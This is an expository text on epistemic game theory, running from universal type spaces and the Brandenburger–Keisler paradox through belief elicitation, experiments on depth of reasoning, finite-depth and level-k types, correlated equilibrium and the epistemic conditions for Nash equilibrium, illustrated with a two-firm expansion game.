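The universal space is enormous, and nobody solves games in it directly. Mertens and Zamir connected it to ordinary modelling by proving that finite type spaces can approximate any hierarchy in it as closely as we like. For example, if Ann thinks the accuracy of Bob's report could be any number between 1/2 and 1, and that Bob knows the number, the model needs infinitely many types of Bob. Rounding his accuracy to the nearest percentage point leaves only about fifty accuracies and changes his belief about demand by less than one percentage point. For hierarchies that never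 settle into a pattern, a finite space can match the first hundred levels closely and fill in the rest arbitrarily. "Close" here means close at each finite level of belief, and types that are close in this sense can still behave very differently.

### A coherent hierarchy that is not a type

Heifetz and Samet's collection need not contain every coherent hierarchy. In *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (1999), they constructed an X and a coherent hierarchy on it that belongs to no type in any type space.

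The construction starts from an example that Andersen and Jessen published in 1948. Take a shrinking sequence of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, A_0 ⊇ A_1 ⊇ A_2 ⊇ …, such that no number belongs to all of them, yet each is scattered through the interval thoroughly enough for a "uniform" draw from it to make sense. We want a random sequence of numbers x_0, x_1, x_2, … that are all equal, with each x_k in A_k. To get the first n numbers, we can draw one number uniformly from A_(n−1) and repeat it n times. The resulting distributions are consistent, since the one for n+1 numbers gives the same probabilities for the first n as the one for n numbers does. But no distribution over infinite sequences agrees with all of them, because it would have to give probability 1 to sequences that repeat a single number belonging to every A_k, and there is no such number.

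The harder step is to turn such sequences into beliefs. Heifetz and Samet first rearrange the example so that every term of the sequence comes from the same set. They then interpret a sequence s_0, s_1, s_2, … as follows. The true state is s_0, Ann is certain that the state is s_1, she is certain that Bob is certain that it is s_2, she is certain that Bob is certain that she is certain that it is s_3, and so on. Each sequence therefore describes a state and a hierarchy for Ann, so the distributions over finite sequences become Bob's beliefs at each finite level. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but no belief about Ann's whole hierarchy fits them all.

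Sets like the A_k have to be non-measurable, so they won't appear in models of firms or auctions. The example matters for the theory because it shows that a coherent hierarchy need not be a type. To find the hierarchies that are types, Heifetz and Samet start with the coherent hierarchies that extend to a single belief about the other player's coherent hierarchies. They then discard any that give weight to hierarchies outside this set, and repeat. This resembles the earlier rounds of common belief in coherence, except that the process may have to continue past infinitely many rounds before it stops. The remaining hierarchies form the universal type space.

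Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, also works without topology but concludes that every hierarchy is a type. This is consistent with Heifetz and Samet's result because Pintér's narrower definition of a hierarchy excludes their 1999 example. Pintér's intuition is that a hierarchy should only describe what a player believes, so players shouldn't learn anything new about the world merely by thinking through its levels, as they can in that example. Whether every hierarchy is a type therefore depends partly on how a hierarchy is defined.

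### Beliefs that outgrow any single space

All of these results assume that probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, questions this assumption because Savage's axioms for rational choice, a standard foundation for subjective probability, guarantee additivity only for finitely many events. A player with finitely additive beliefs can treat a number as drawn uniformly from all the whole numbers, assigning probability 0 to each number and 1 to the whole set.

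Meier finds that the answer then depends on which sets count as events. If there is a limit on how many events players can combine into a new one, a universal type space exists for each such limit. But if *every* set of states counts as an event, there is no universal type space, because two states can agree on every description up to some infinite length and still differ on a longer one. This happens however long the descriptions get, so no space can contain all the distinctions.

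Something similar happens when we replace probability with knowledge. Ann can consistently know that Bob will expand on some day without there being any day by which she knows he will have done so. With countably additive probability, however, if she is certain that he will expand eventually, there must be some day by which she is at least 99% sure he will have done so. Beliefs about an infinite list of possibilities are thus tied to beliefs about its finite parts, and this link lets the probabilistic hierarchy close after the finite levels. Knowledge lacks the link, and Heifetz and Samet report that there is no universal space for knowledge. More generally, according to *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (1999), whether a countable hierarchy is enough may depend on the "richness" of the underlying states.

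### Complete type structures and the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

We can require "all possible beliefs" to be present without mentioning hierarchies. A type structure is *complete* if every belief map is onto, meaning that every possible belief about X and the other player's types belongs to some type. Ann and Bob's structure is not complete, since no type of Bob gives high demand a probability of 60%. No finite structure is complete when X has more than one element, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs about X. H* is complete because g is onto.

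Completeness is useful in games with several moves. A player who sees a surprising move may look for a belief that would make the move sensible, but can attribute that belief to the opponent only if the type structure has a type that holds it.

*When do type structures contain all hierarchies of beliefs?* (Friedenberg 2010) asks whether modellers can check that a structure includes every hierarchy by checking that it is complete, meaning that it has a type for every belief about the types in the structure. This test works under topological conditions. *Complete Conditional Type Structures* (De Vito 2023) extends the result to beliefs that players revise during a game. A complete structure contains every hierarchy if its type sets are compact and its belief maps continuous, and under a weaker condition it contains every belief of each finite order. The conditions matter because completeness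 alone does not ensure that a structure has the types we need. *Iterated Dominance Revisited* (Friedenberg and Keisler 2020) gives a finite game and a complete type structure in which no state is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality.

A more basic obstacle appears if we describe beliefs by what a player considers possible, without probabilities. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, call a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others, the player's *assumption*. They then show that the following cannot be true:

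*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

To see why, we can ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Either answer implies its opposite. If she does, then in her view what Bob assumes about her is right, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then what Bob assumes about her is false, so she does believe it is wrong.

Words such as "wrong" can hide mistakes, so Brandenburger and Keisler also give a version without them. Each player has a set of states, and in each state the player considers some of the other player's states possible. A player *believes* a statement if it holds in every state the player considers possible, and *assumes* it if it also holds in no other state. Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x, Bob rules out x. Now suppose that in some state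 x_0, Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

- If x_0 is in D, pick any state y_0 of Bob's that x_0 considers possible. By the definition of D, y_0 rules out x_0. But y_0 assumes D, so it considers possible everything in D, including x_0.
- If x_0 is not in D, some state y_0 that x_0 considers possible also considers x_0 possible. But y_0 assumes D, so it considers possible only states in D, and x_0 would have to be in D after all.

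So no such x_0 exists. Brandenburger and Keisler use this to prove that every belief model of this kind has a hole, meaning that some first-order statement about one player is true in some state but the other player never assumes it.

H* avoids this problem partly because of the sizes of the sets involved. Cantor's theorem says that a set always has more subsets than elements, so if players could assume any subset of the other's states, at least one player would have too few states to represent every possible assumption. But a Polish space has no more probability distributions than there are real numbers, so size doesn't rule out a one-to-one match between H* and Δ(X × H*).

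The escape limits what players can express, as Brandenburger and Keisler show in their own setting. They construct models in which players can assume every statement built without "not", but can't express D, although they can express its negation. Models in which every possible statement is *believed* by some state also exist, so the trouble comes from assuming exactly a statement and nothing stronger. It also takes two players, because if only Bob's states have to be able to assume everything about Ann, we can give him enough states.

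### What follows for the meaning of a type

If we read a Harsanyi type such as Bob-high as a complete account of what Bob believes about demand, about Ann's beliefs and so on, then under the usual assumptions there is a type for every such account that is coherent and takes Ann to be coherent too. This removes one objection to treating a type as a state of mind, which is that some states of mind might have no corresponding type.

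The result leaves open whether a type is more than its hierarchy, because we place a type in H* by discarding everything else about it. If Bob-high also stands for a particular report on Bob's desk, we discard the report, and the proof doesn't establish whether the report mattered.

What counts as "every belief" also depends on X. If X contains only demand levels, H* leaves out Bob's beliefs about wages and about which action Ann will choose. Including them would require enlarging X and building a new universal space. H* also can't represent a player who stops thinking after the third level, because every hierarchy in it has infinitely many levels.

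### Must the players know the type space?

Bob uses Ann's belief map to work out what she will do. He seems to need to know her map, she to know that he knows it, and so on, which would make the type space common knowledge. That would be an awkward assumption in a theory designed for players who don't know the game they are in.

Brandenburger and Dekel show in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* that assuming common knowledge of what each type believes involves no loss of generality under two conditions. The states must be rich enough to include the players' hierarchies, and there must be common knowledge of coherence. In H*, a type is a hierarchy of beliefs. Bob can therefore be unsure which type Ann is, but not what a given type believes, so any doubt he has about Ann's beliefs is a doubt about her type.

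Using a small type space, by contrast, imposes substantive assumptions about the two firms that could be false. In the four-row table, it is common belief that Ann sees demand and that Bob's report is right with probability 3/4. If Ann suspects that Bob has bought a better report, the table omits that belief, and we need more types. We can always add them, and the process ends with H*. H* even contains the Bob who thinks his report is right with probability 9/10 while knowing that Ann puts the probability at only 3/4, so common belief in H* does not imply a common prior.

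A modeller who uses a small table assumes that the players' beliefs, at every level, are limited to those in the table, though the players don't need to have seen it. Battigalli's requirement that the situation be "transparent" to the players is a strong assumption for Ann and Bob's four types and a very weak one for H*.

Brandenburger and Keisler argue that if analysts can describe a game in first-order logic, the players should be able to as well, unless we privilege the analyst. But they prove that players with that language can formulate statements about each other that they can't assume. H* avoids this problem by describing beliefs as probability distributions, so the claim that it contains every belief holds only for beliefs of that form.

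## Is a type a player's state of mind?

On the psychological reading, the type Bob-high describes what Bob wants and his whole hierarchy of beliefs. Type spaces can represent such hierarchies, but whether real people have them depends on what "having" one means.

Under the strong form of this reading, players have every level of belief in mind. This can't be literally true, because nobody has infinitely many separate thoughts. But Bob doesn't need to store each level. If he takes it to be common belief that Ann sees demand and that his report is right with probability 3/4, he can work out any level when he needs it, just as someone who can add can do a sum they have never seen before. The strong form then becomes a claim about how far people reason when a decision depends on it, which experiments can test.

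The weak form of this reading treats a hierarchy as a set of dispositions. Bob has a third-order belief if he would accept some bets on Ann's second-order beliefs and refuse others, even if he has never thought about the matter. Dekel and Siniscalchi take roughly this position. They regard types as mere devices for writing hierarchies down, but they want it to be possible, at least in principle, to elicit the hierarchies from a player's choices.

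### Measuring beliefs with bets

Suppose Bob cares only about his expected winnings. An experimenter asks him to state a probability q that demand is high, and promises to pay him 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it is high and 1 − q² dollars if it is low. If Bob's real belief is p, his expected payment is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so he does best by stating q = p. Bob-high expects about 81 cents if he states his true belief of 3/4, but only 75 cents if he exaggerates to 1 or hedges to 1/2.

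The experimenter can now ask Ann to bet on Bob's answer. Ann-high thinks there is a 3/4 chance that he will state 3/4, so she will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he does. Ann-low will pay only 25 cents. These prices reveal second-order beliefs, and Bob can bet on them in turn. Bob-high thinks there is a 3/4 chance that Ann's price is 75 cents and a 1/4 chance that it is 25 cents, so he expects 62.5 cents on average. This is the 5/8 we found earlier by substituting one row of the type space into another.

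Some of the tickets have to cover combinations of events. Suppose one ticket pays if demand is high and another pays if Ann is certain that it is high. The price Bob would pay for each ticket could be the same whether he thinks Ann is always right or, as in the earlier comparison, wrong half the time. But a ticket that pays $1 if demand is high *and* Ann is certain that it is low would be worth nothing to him in the first case and 25 cents in the second.

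The method also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Bob whatever happens. If his firm prospers when demand is high, an extra dollar may be worth less to him then, and he may offer less than 75 cents for the first ticket even though he believes the probability of high demand is 3/4. Dekel and Siniscalchi assume that this problem doesn't arise, as most game theorists do.

### Why a type has no beliefs about its own choice

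We can't use bets to learn what Bob believes about his own action, because he controls the outcome. Suppose the game's payoffs are in dollars and Ann follows demand. Bob-low expects to lose 50 cents by expanding, so he holds back. If we sell him a ticket that pays $1 when he expands, he will expand, and we can't infer from the price he paid what he had expected to do.

For this reason, Dekel and Siniscalchi leave out what they call "introspective" beliefs, meaning a player's beliefs about their own strategy and beliefs. Much of the literature follows Aumann and includes them. If players' introspective beliefs are correct, any player who believes they are rational is rational, so common belief in rationality guarantees rational behaviour. Without introspective beliefs, rationality has to be assumed separately, because two players could each be certain that the other is rational, and so on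 at every level, while both act irrationally.

People have expectations about their own future actions, and a full account of a person's state of mind would include them. A type that omits these expectations at best describes the part of that state of mind that we could infer from the person's bets about other people.

### Do the bets change the game?

Offering bets to the players can also change the beliefs the bets are supposed to measure. In the variation where Ann learns nothing about demand, Bob-high gains from expanding only if she holds back. If he dislikes risk, a ticket that pays when Ann expands insures him, so he might buy it and expand where he would otherwise have held back. If Ann knows he can buy such a ticket, she has more reason to expect him to expand, and so more reason to hold back. Bob can follow this reasoning too, so his belief about Ann's action may differ from the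 one he had before anyone mentioned tickets.

Mariotti raised a related problem for the foundations of the theory in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality* (1995). Savage's account of subjective probability starts from a person's preferences among *acts*, which assign a consequence to each state of nature. Mariotti showed that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with some elementary principles of game theory, and attributed the conflict to the framework of states and acts. The framework suits a decision-maker facing the weather better than one facing an opponent, because the weather doesn't respond to the available acts.

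Dekel and Siniscalchi cite several replies. Battigalli answered Mariotti in 1996. Aumann and Jacques Drèze, who themselves raised the worry about added bets in 2009, noted that if rationality is common belief, an experimenter can elicit beliefs using bets with suitably small payoffs. This is only a partial solution because their method doesn't pin down a unique belief and covers only first-order beliefs. Siniscalchi's 2014 proposal adds the bets in a different way and, according to Dekel and Siniscalchi, avoids all of these difficulties. The replies make the weak form of the psychological reading defensible in principle, but they don't establish whether actual people would give stable answers to questions about their fifth-order beliefs.

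### How many levels do people use?

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, estimated this from people's choices, without asking about their beliefs. In each game, four players form a ring, with player 4 followed by player 1. Each player's earnings depend on their own action and the next player's. Everyone has three actions, and one of player 4's is best whatever player 1 does.

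Each subject played all four positions in two versions of the game. The versions differ only in player 4's earnings, which make action *a* best in one version and action *c* best in the other. A rational person in position 4 therefore switches from *a* to *c*. Someone in position 3 has the same earnings table in both versions, and has a reason to switch only if they expect player 4 to respond to the change. Someone in position 2 has to expect player 3 to expect this, and someone in position 1 needs one more level of expectation. Kneeland assumes that people who don't reason far enough to notice the change make the same choice in both versions.

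| What the subject's choices indicate | Positions in which the choice changes | Share of subjects reaching at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4 | 93% |
| Also believes others are rational | 3 and 4 | 71% |
| Also believes that others believe this | 2, 3 and 4 | 44% |
| Goes at least one level further | All four | 22% |

Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) reports that subjects had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game, had new partners each time and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end. They received $5 for attending, plus their earnings from one randomly drawn game. Of the 116 subjects, 79 exactly matched one of the four predicted patterns, and Kneeland classified most of the rest by allowing for mistakes. Because each subject made eight choices with three options each, this is a good fit for a theory about unobservable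 beliefs.

The typical subject thus acted on the belief that others are rational and went no further. With a ring of only four players, the experiment couldn't test whether anyone in the top group would have continued to the tenth level. It also measures beliefs about *rationality*, which are only one part of a hierarchy. Someone who can follow six levels of reasoning but doubts that strangers in a laboratory will follow two would look like a shallow thinker in this experiment.

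Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that a game's structure can strongly affect the level of reasoning inferred from play, even enough to invalidate the result. They derived a new class of ring games from axioms and compared how the same people were classified in these games and in standard ones. If a person's level changes from game to game, it isn't a fixed trait, and Kneeland's percentages describe only how people reasoned in the games Kneeland used.

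Asking people directly about their beliefs gives less orderly results. *First- and Second-order Subjective Expectations in Strategic Decision-Making* (Manski and Neri, 2013) reports an experiment in which one subject hides $10 in box A or box B and another chooses a box to open. Each states a probability for the other's choice, then a second-order belief, by spreading probability over six ranges in which the other's stated probability might fall. Choices were optimal given first-order beliefs 89 percent of the time and given second-order beliefs 75 percent of the time. But many subjects thought both boxes equally likely, which makes either choice optimal, so random choices would have been optimal 73 percent of the time. Excluding cases of indifference, the figures were 81 and 57 percent, against 50 percent for chance, so second-order beliefs predicted choices poorly.

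Manski and Neri also checked whether the two orders of belief matched. Suppose a hider thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the seeker will open box A, but only a 30 percent chance that the seeker considers A the more likely hiding place. These numbers don't match if seekers open the box they consider more likely. Exact matches were only slightly more common than they would be if people answered at random. A coherent hierarchy doesn't require a match, since a hider who expects seekers to make mistakes can hold both beliefs without contradiction. Even so, we would expect a closer match if most people had definite second-order beliefs and acted on them.

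Even first-order beliefs predict choices imperfectly. In experiments that elicit these beliefs, subjects choose a best reply to their own stated belief between about 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment.

More recently, Calford and Chakraborty looked for inconsistency between the levels. In *Higher-order Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2021; journal version 2025), they had four players move in turn in a game where their actions reveal first- and higher-order beliefs about one another's preferences. The game has only one equilibrium in which every player's plan remains optimal at each point, and the subjects reached it less than 5 percent of the time. This result is a reason for caution about inferring people's higher-order beliefs from an equilibrium. The low rate alone doesn't show how many levels the subjects used, since a single wrong belief at a low level can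 be enough to move play away from the equilibrium.

Together, these experiments count against the strong form of the reading. People often act on one or two levels of belief about others, and a minority act on three or more. The experiments count less against the weak form because it concerns what people would do if offered the right bets, but their answers are already noisy at the second level of belief.

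### Types that stop at a finite level

Unfolding an ordinary type always produces another level of belief. In *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, Kets (2014) prevents this by limiting the events to which a type can assign a probability.

In one of Kets's examples, Ann and Bob have four types each, and every type is certain about everything it has a belief about. The table shows Ann's types, and Bob's mirror them.

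| Ann's type | Belief in an ordinary type space | Belief in a type space of depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann-1 | High demand, Bob-1 | High demand, Bob-1 or Bob-2 |
| Ann-2 | High demand, Bob-3 | High demand, Bob-3 or Bob-4 |
| Ann-3 | Low demand, Bob-2 | Low demand, Bob-1 or Bob-2 |
| Ann-4 | Low demand, Bob-3 | Low demand, Bob-3 or Bob-4 |

In the middle column, Ann-1 is certain of Bob-1, who is certain of Ann-1, so it is common belief between them that demand is high. In the right-hand column, Ann-1 gives probability 1 to the pair Bob-1 and Bob-2 but no probability, not even zero, to either one separately. Both types of Bob believe that demand is high, so she believes that Bob believes it. But Bob-1 thinks that Ann believes demand is high, while Bob-2 thinks she believes it is low. Ann-1 therefore has no belief about what Bob thinks she believes. If she thought each possibility 50 percent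 likely, she would have a third-order belief.

The belief map now has an extra ingredient. Each type has its own list of events, Σ(t_i), and

π_i(t_i) ∈ Δ(Θ × T_-i, Σ(t_i))

meaning that the distribution is defined only for payoff states combined with the groups of types on that list. A type of depth k separates two of the other player's types only if they differ somewhere in their first k − 1 levels of belief. This looks circular, because Ann's groups depend on Bob's beliefs and Bob's beliefs depend on his own groups. Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, avoids the circle by starting with all the types in one group. We then separate types that differ in their beliefs about demand, use those groups to separate types that differ in their second-order beliefs, and continue up to the required depth.

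Kets extends Mertens and Zamir's result by showing that every hierarchy, whatever its depth, belongs to a type in some space of this sort. But Kets also shows that no single type space contains all the others, so an analyst can no longer use one large space to study rationalizable behaviour in every possible situation.

Limiting depth also changes which equilibria are possible. Suppose Ann wants to choose the same action as Bob, and that Bob-1 expands while Bob-2 holds back. Ann-1 has no probability for either type, so she can't calculate which action is better for her. Bob's strategy therefore can't be part of an equilibrium in the depth-2 space, although an ordinary type could reply to it. Kets proves that for any finite-depth type space and any ordinary one, some game has an equilibrium in the ordinary space with no counterpart in the finite-depth space. Conversely, a suitable ordinary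 space reproduces every equilibrium of the finite-depth space. So a modeller who uses ordinary types for players of limited depth may predict too many equilibria, but won't miss any if they choose the right space.

### How level-k models differ

Experimental economists more often describe limited reasoning with *level-k* models. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, usually at random. A level-1 player gives a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In one game, many people each guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average about 50, so a level-1 player guesses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. In a *cognitive hierarchy* model, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels.

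A level therefore comes with a predicted action, while a finite-depth type specifies only beliefs, and a solution concept is needed to predict the action. Kets objects that level-k models don't model beliefs and behaviour separately, which makes it hard to study the effect of limited reasoning by itself. In these models, as in a 2018 model by Heifetz and Kets, every player also thinks the others are less sophisticated. This isn't true of the types in the table above, because Ann and Bob both have depth 2.

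Level-k behaviour can arise without any limit on a player's ability to reason. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, treats "level k" as the name of a type in a model where every player is rational and has an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. A level-0 type gets the same payoff whatever happens, so choosing at random is rational for it. A level-k type considers only lower-numbered types possible and expects a level-0 opponent to randomize, and all of this is common belief. Liu proves that further reasoning can't change a level-k type's options after k rounds of deletion, so such a player stops at k because there is no reason to continue. Apart from exceptional cases, the resulting behaviour is the same as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

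Two people can therefore make the same choices in such a game when one reasons to a shallow depth and the other has an infinite hierarchy of beliefs but expects everyone else to reason shallowly. Liu concludes that observable behaviour can't distinguish them. The two-player guessing game is an extreme case, since guessing 0 is best for every type above level 0 and the guess can't be used to tell how far above level 0 a type is. This limits what can be concluded about the strong form from Kneeland's results. It is less of a problem for the weak form, though its supporters would still need bets on higher-order beliefs to tell the two people apart.

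### Preferences in place of probabilities

So far, every type's beliefs have been a probability distribution, even if it covers only some events, but Bob's beliefs might not take that form. Suppose he will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if demand is high, and at most 40 cents for one that pays $1 if demand is low. Together the tickets always pay exactly $1, but his prices add up to 80 cents. No probability p fits these prices, because p and 1 − p can't both be 0.4. Bob is cautious in the same way as someone who avoids the urn with unknown proportions, and this caution isn't obviously a mistake.

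Larry Epstein and Tan Wang showed in 1996 how to construct types for a wide class of such players from hierarchies of *preferences*. The first level describes how Ann ranks acts that give her different prizes depending on what Bob does. The next describes how Bob ranks acts whose prizes depend on what Ann does and on her first ranking, and so on. A type then corresponds to a ranking of acts, whereas an ordinary type corresponds to a probability distribution. When the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, we can recover the distribution from it. *Universal interactive preferences* (Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee, 2016) belongs to the same line of work, which Kets describes as making room for players who aren't "probabilistically sophisticated".

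Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer extended the "wants" side of a type in a 2010 paper. In their model, a player's preferences can depend on the other player's preferences as well as on material outcomes. Ann might be willing to share a market with a generous rival but not with a greedy one. A description of what she wants must include how she responds to what Bob wants, and what Bob wants may depend on how he responds to her. This produces a regress like the one Harsanyi faced with beliefs, even if both players know every fact about costs and demand.

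Preference-based types suit the weak form of the psychological reading well, since bets reveal preferences directly but reveal probabilities only with extra assumptions. They also bring the type closer to a pattern of choices. In *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) contrast a "mentalistic" view, in which preferences are refined versions of ordinary desires, with a "behaviouristic" one, in which they are only consistent patterns of choice. They object that if we derive both preferences and beliefs from a player's choice in the game, we can't use them to explain that choice. Eliciting them from bets avoids this circularity as long as the bets are separate from the choice we want to explain. For example, if Bob's bets show that he thinks high demand is likely, we could then predict that he will expand.

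### Where do the beliefs come from?

Even perfect elicitation would tell us only what Bob believes, not why he believes it. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey took up this question in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). They argued that a player should form probabilities for what the others will do and maximize expected utility, as in any other decision. The theory of rational choice doesn't determine what those probabilities should be. Kadane and Larkey suggested that economists look to fields such as cognitive psychology to learn where the probabilities come from. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) likewise treats whether the other players are rational, and whether they think you are, as an empirical matter.

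Harsanyi replied the same year, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that this approach ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He saw the task of game theory as working out which probabilities it is rational to have about such opponents. He thought the theory could help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

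The two versions of the Ann and Bob example support different sides. When Ann sees demand, Harsanyi's piece of information is enough for Bob to work out how each of her types will act, without a psychologist's help. When she learns nothing about demand, common belief in rationality doesn't rule out any action, so Bob's expectation of what she will do has to come from something else.

Larrouy and Lecouteux propose that people form beliefs about each other by *simulation*, which psychologists have studied as a way of reading other minds. They use a game in which two players each choose A or B. Both earn $3 if both choose A and $1 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets nothing and the other gets $2. A is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to choose it. To form that belief, player 1 imagines being player 2, with player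 2's aims and beliefs, decides what to choose in that position, and expects player 2 to choose the same.

The simulation's result still depends on the belief that player 1 first attributes to player 2. If player 1 imagines a player 2 who expects A, the simulation ends with both choosing A, and likewise for B. Larrouy and Lecouteux let players revise inconsistent beliefs, but more than one outcome can remain. They also cite evidence that people project too much of themselves onto others. Simulation plausibly describes how a player gets from one belief to another, but the starting belief is still an empirical question, as Kadane and Larkey said.

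## Does a type say what the player will do?

Even if Bob's bets show that he thinks high demand is likely, we also need to know his strategy to predict that he will expand. In the Bayesian games described so far, the strategy is not part of the type. Other models build behaviour into the types. Some give each type beliefs about what the others will do, some add the type's own action, and some define a type entirely by the strategy it follows.

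To compare them, suppose both firms in the expansion game know only that demand is high with probability 3/5. Expanding then earns an average of 3/5 × 4 + 2/5 × (−1) = 2 if the rival holds back and 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × (−4) = −1 if the rival expands. Holding back earns 0. Both firms know these numbers, so they are unsure only about each other.

### Types with beliefs about actions

An *epistemic type structure* includes the other players' actions in the basic uncertainty. In this game there is nothing else to be unsure of, so the belief map becomes

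π_i: T_i → Δ(A_-i × T_-i)

where A_-i is the set of the others' possible actions. Here is a small structure for Ann and Bob:

| Type | What the type is certain of |
|---|---|
| Ann-open | Bob holds back and is Bob-crowded |
| Ann-crowded | Bob expands and is Bob-open |
| Bob-open | Ann holds back and is Ann-crowded |
| Bob-crowded | Ann expands and is Ann-open |

The table leaves Ann-open's own action free. Expanding is best for her, but the model also allows an Ann-open who holds back. Rationality is therefore a property of an action and a type together:

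R_i = {(a_i, t_i) : a_i is a best reply to t_i's belief about A_-i}

This set contains the pair (expand, Ann-open) but not (hold back, Ann-open). To predict what Ann-open will do, we must also assume she is rational. Even that assumption isn't always enough to predict what a type will do. If a type of Ann assigns probability 2/3 to Bob expanding, she expects 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0 from expanding, the same as from holding back, so both actions are rational for her.

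Epistemic structures also allow a player to expect irrational behaviour. We could add a type of Ann that is certain Bob is Bob-crowded and will expand anyway. Authors who use Bayesian games usually assume that everyone chooses optimally and that nobody doubts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a convention that Harsanyi and later authors followed, not a limit of his formalism.

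### Types that include an action

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, went further by having a state of the world specify everything that any player might be unsure of, including every player's action. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, expressed the same idea with types, each of which has a probability distribution over the other players' types, a payoff function and an action.

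Aumann wanted to explain why players would end up in any kind of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann plays her part because she expects Bob to play his, and he plays his because he expects her to play hers, which looks circular. Aumann instead assumed that the players share a common prior and that, at every state, each player's action maximizes expected payoff given that player's information. These assumptions imply that the players' actions form a *correlated equilibrium*.

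To see what this means, imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known distribution P and privately tells each player only their own part. P is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying when the others obey. In symbols, for every action a_i that player i might hear and every alternative b_i,

Σ P(a_i, a_-i) · [u_i(a_i, a_-i) − u_i(b_i, a_-i)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the others' actions a_-i.

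Aumann's example is the game of "chicken", which we can restate as a market with two firms. Each firm earns 6 if both hold back and 0 if both expand. If only one expands, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. Suppose the mediator never tells both firms to expand and chooses each of the other three pairs of instructions with probability 1/3. If Ann hears "hold back", Bob is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from expanding. If she hears "expand", she knows that Bob will hold back, so she earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by holding back. Each firm earns 5 on average, compared with 4⅔ in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize.

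Aumann's theorem doesn't need a real mediator, because the players' private information can replace the mediator's instructions. Whenever Ann expands, expanding is best given what she knows. It is therefore also best on average across all the situations in which she expands, so the inequality holds. The converse also holds, since we can turn any correlated equilibrium into a model of rational players by making each instruction a type.

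Aumann's conclusion that Bayesian rationality leads to correlated equilibrium depends heavily on the common prior. He gives an example of a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in which rational players without a common prior can each expect to win 3 from the other. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that Bayesian rationality makes correlated equilibrium unavoidable, because the conclusion also relies on strategic independence, roughly the assumption that one player's choice doesn't alter the odds of the others' choices.

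### What players must know for a Nash equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players have to know for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. By "know" they mean "assign probability 1 to". They call a player's belief about the others' actions a *conjecture*. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoff functions, both conjectures, and that both players are rational.

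Suppose Ann thinks Bob will expand with probability 1/2. She then expects a payoff of 1/2 from expanding, so she will expand if she is rational. If Bob knows her conjecture and knows she is rational, he must be certain that she will expand, so his best choice is to hold back. If Ann also knows Bob's conjecture and knows he is rational, she must be certain that he will hold back, which contradicts her original belief. Repeating this for other starting beliefs leaves only three possibilities: Ann is certain to expand and Bob to hold back, Bob is certain to expand and Ann to hold back, or each thinks the other will expand with probability 2/3. These are the game's three Nash equilibria.

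With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also need a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if they match. A third player, Carol, can either accept 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays 3 if she is right and nothing otherwise. Everyone thinks each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. But Carol thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, so she expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. In a Nash equilibrium, the players act independently, so the bet would be worth only 1.5 and Carol should refuse it. Without a common prior, then, all three players' conjectures and rationality can be common knowledge even though the conjectures don't form a Nash equilibrium.

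One person could know another's conjecture, as in Aumann and Brandenburger's example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. She knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she knows. Aumann and Brandenburger add that they don't want to make too much of the story.

Dekel and Siniscalchi emphasize that these results are about beliefs. If Ann and Bob each think the other will expand with probability 2/3, both might expand and lose money, but their beliefs would still be in equilibrium. This model gives each type an action so that Ann's belief about Bob's type is also a belief about what he will do.

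### Does a player whose type includes an action still choose?

Ann can still do whatever she wants, even if "expand" is already part of her type. The state records what she does, and if she did something else, the state would be different. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore call it a misunderstanding to object that she has nothing left to decide. Aumann explains that the model describes the game from the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will choose. Ann has to take this point of view too, because Bob doesn't know her choice and she needs to work out what he expects.

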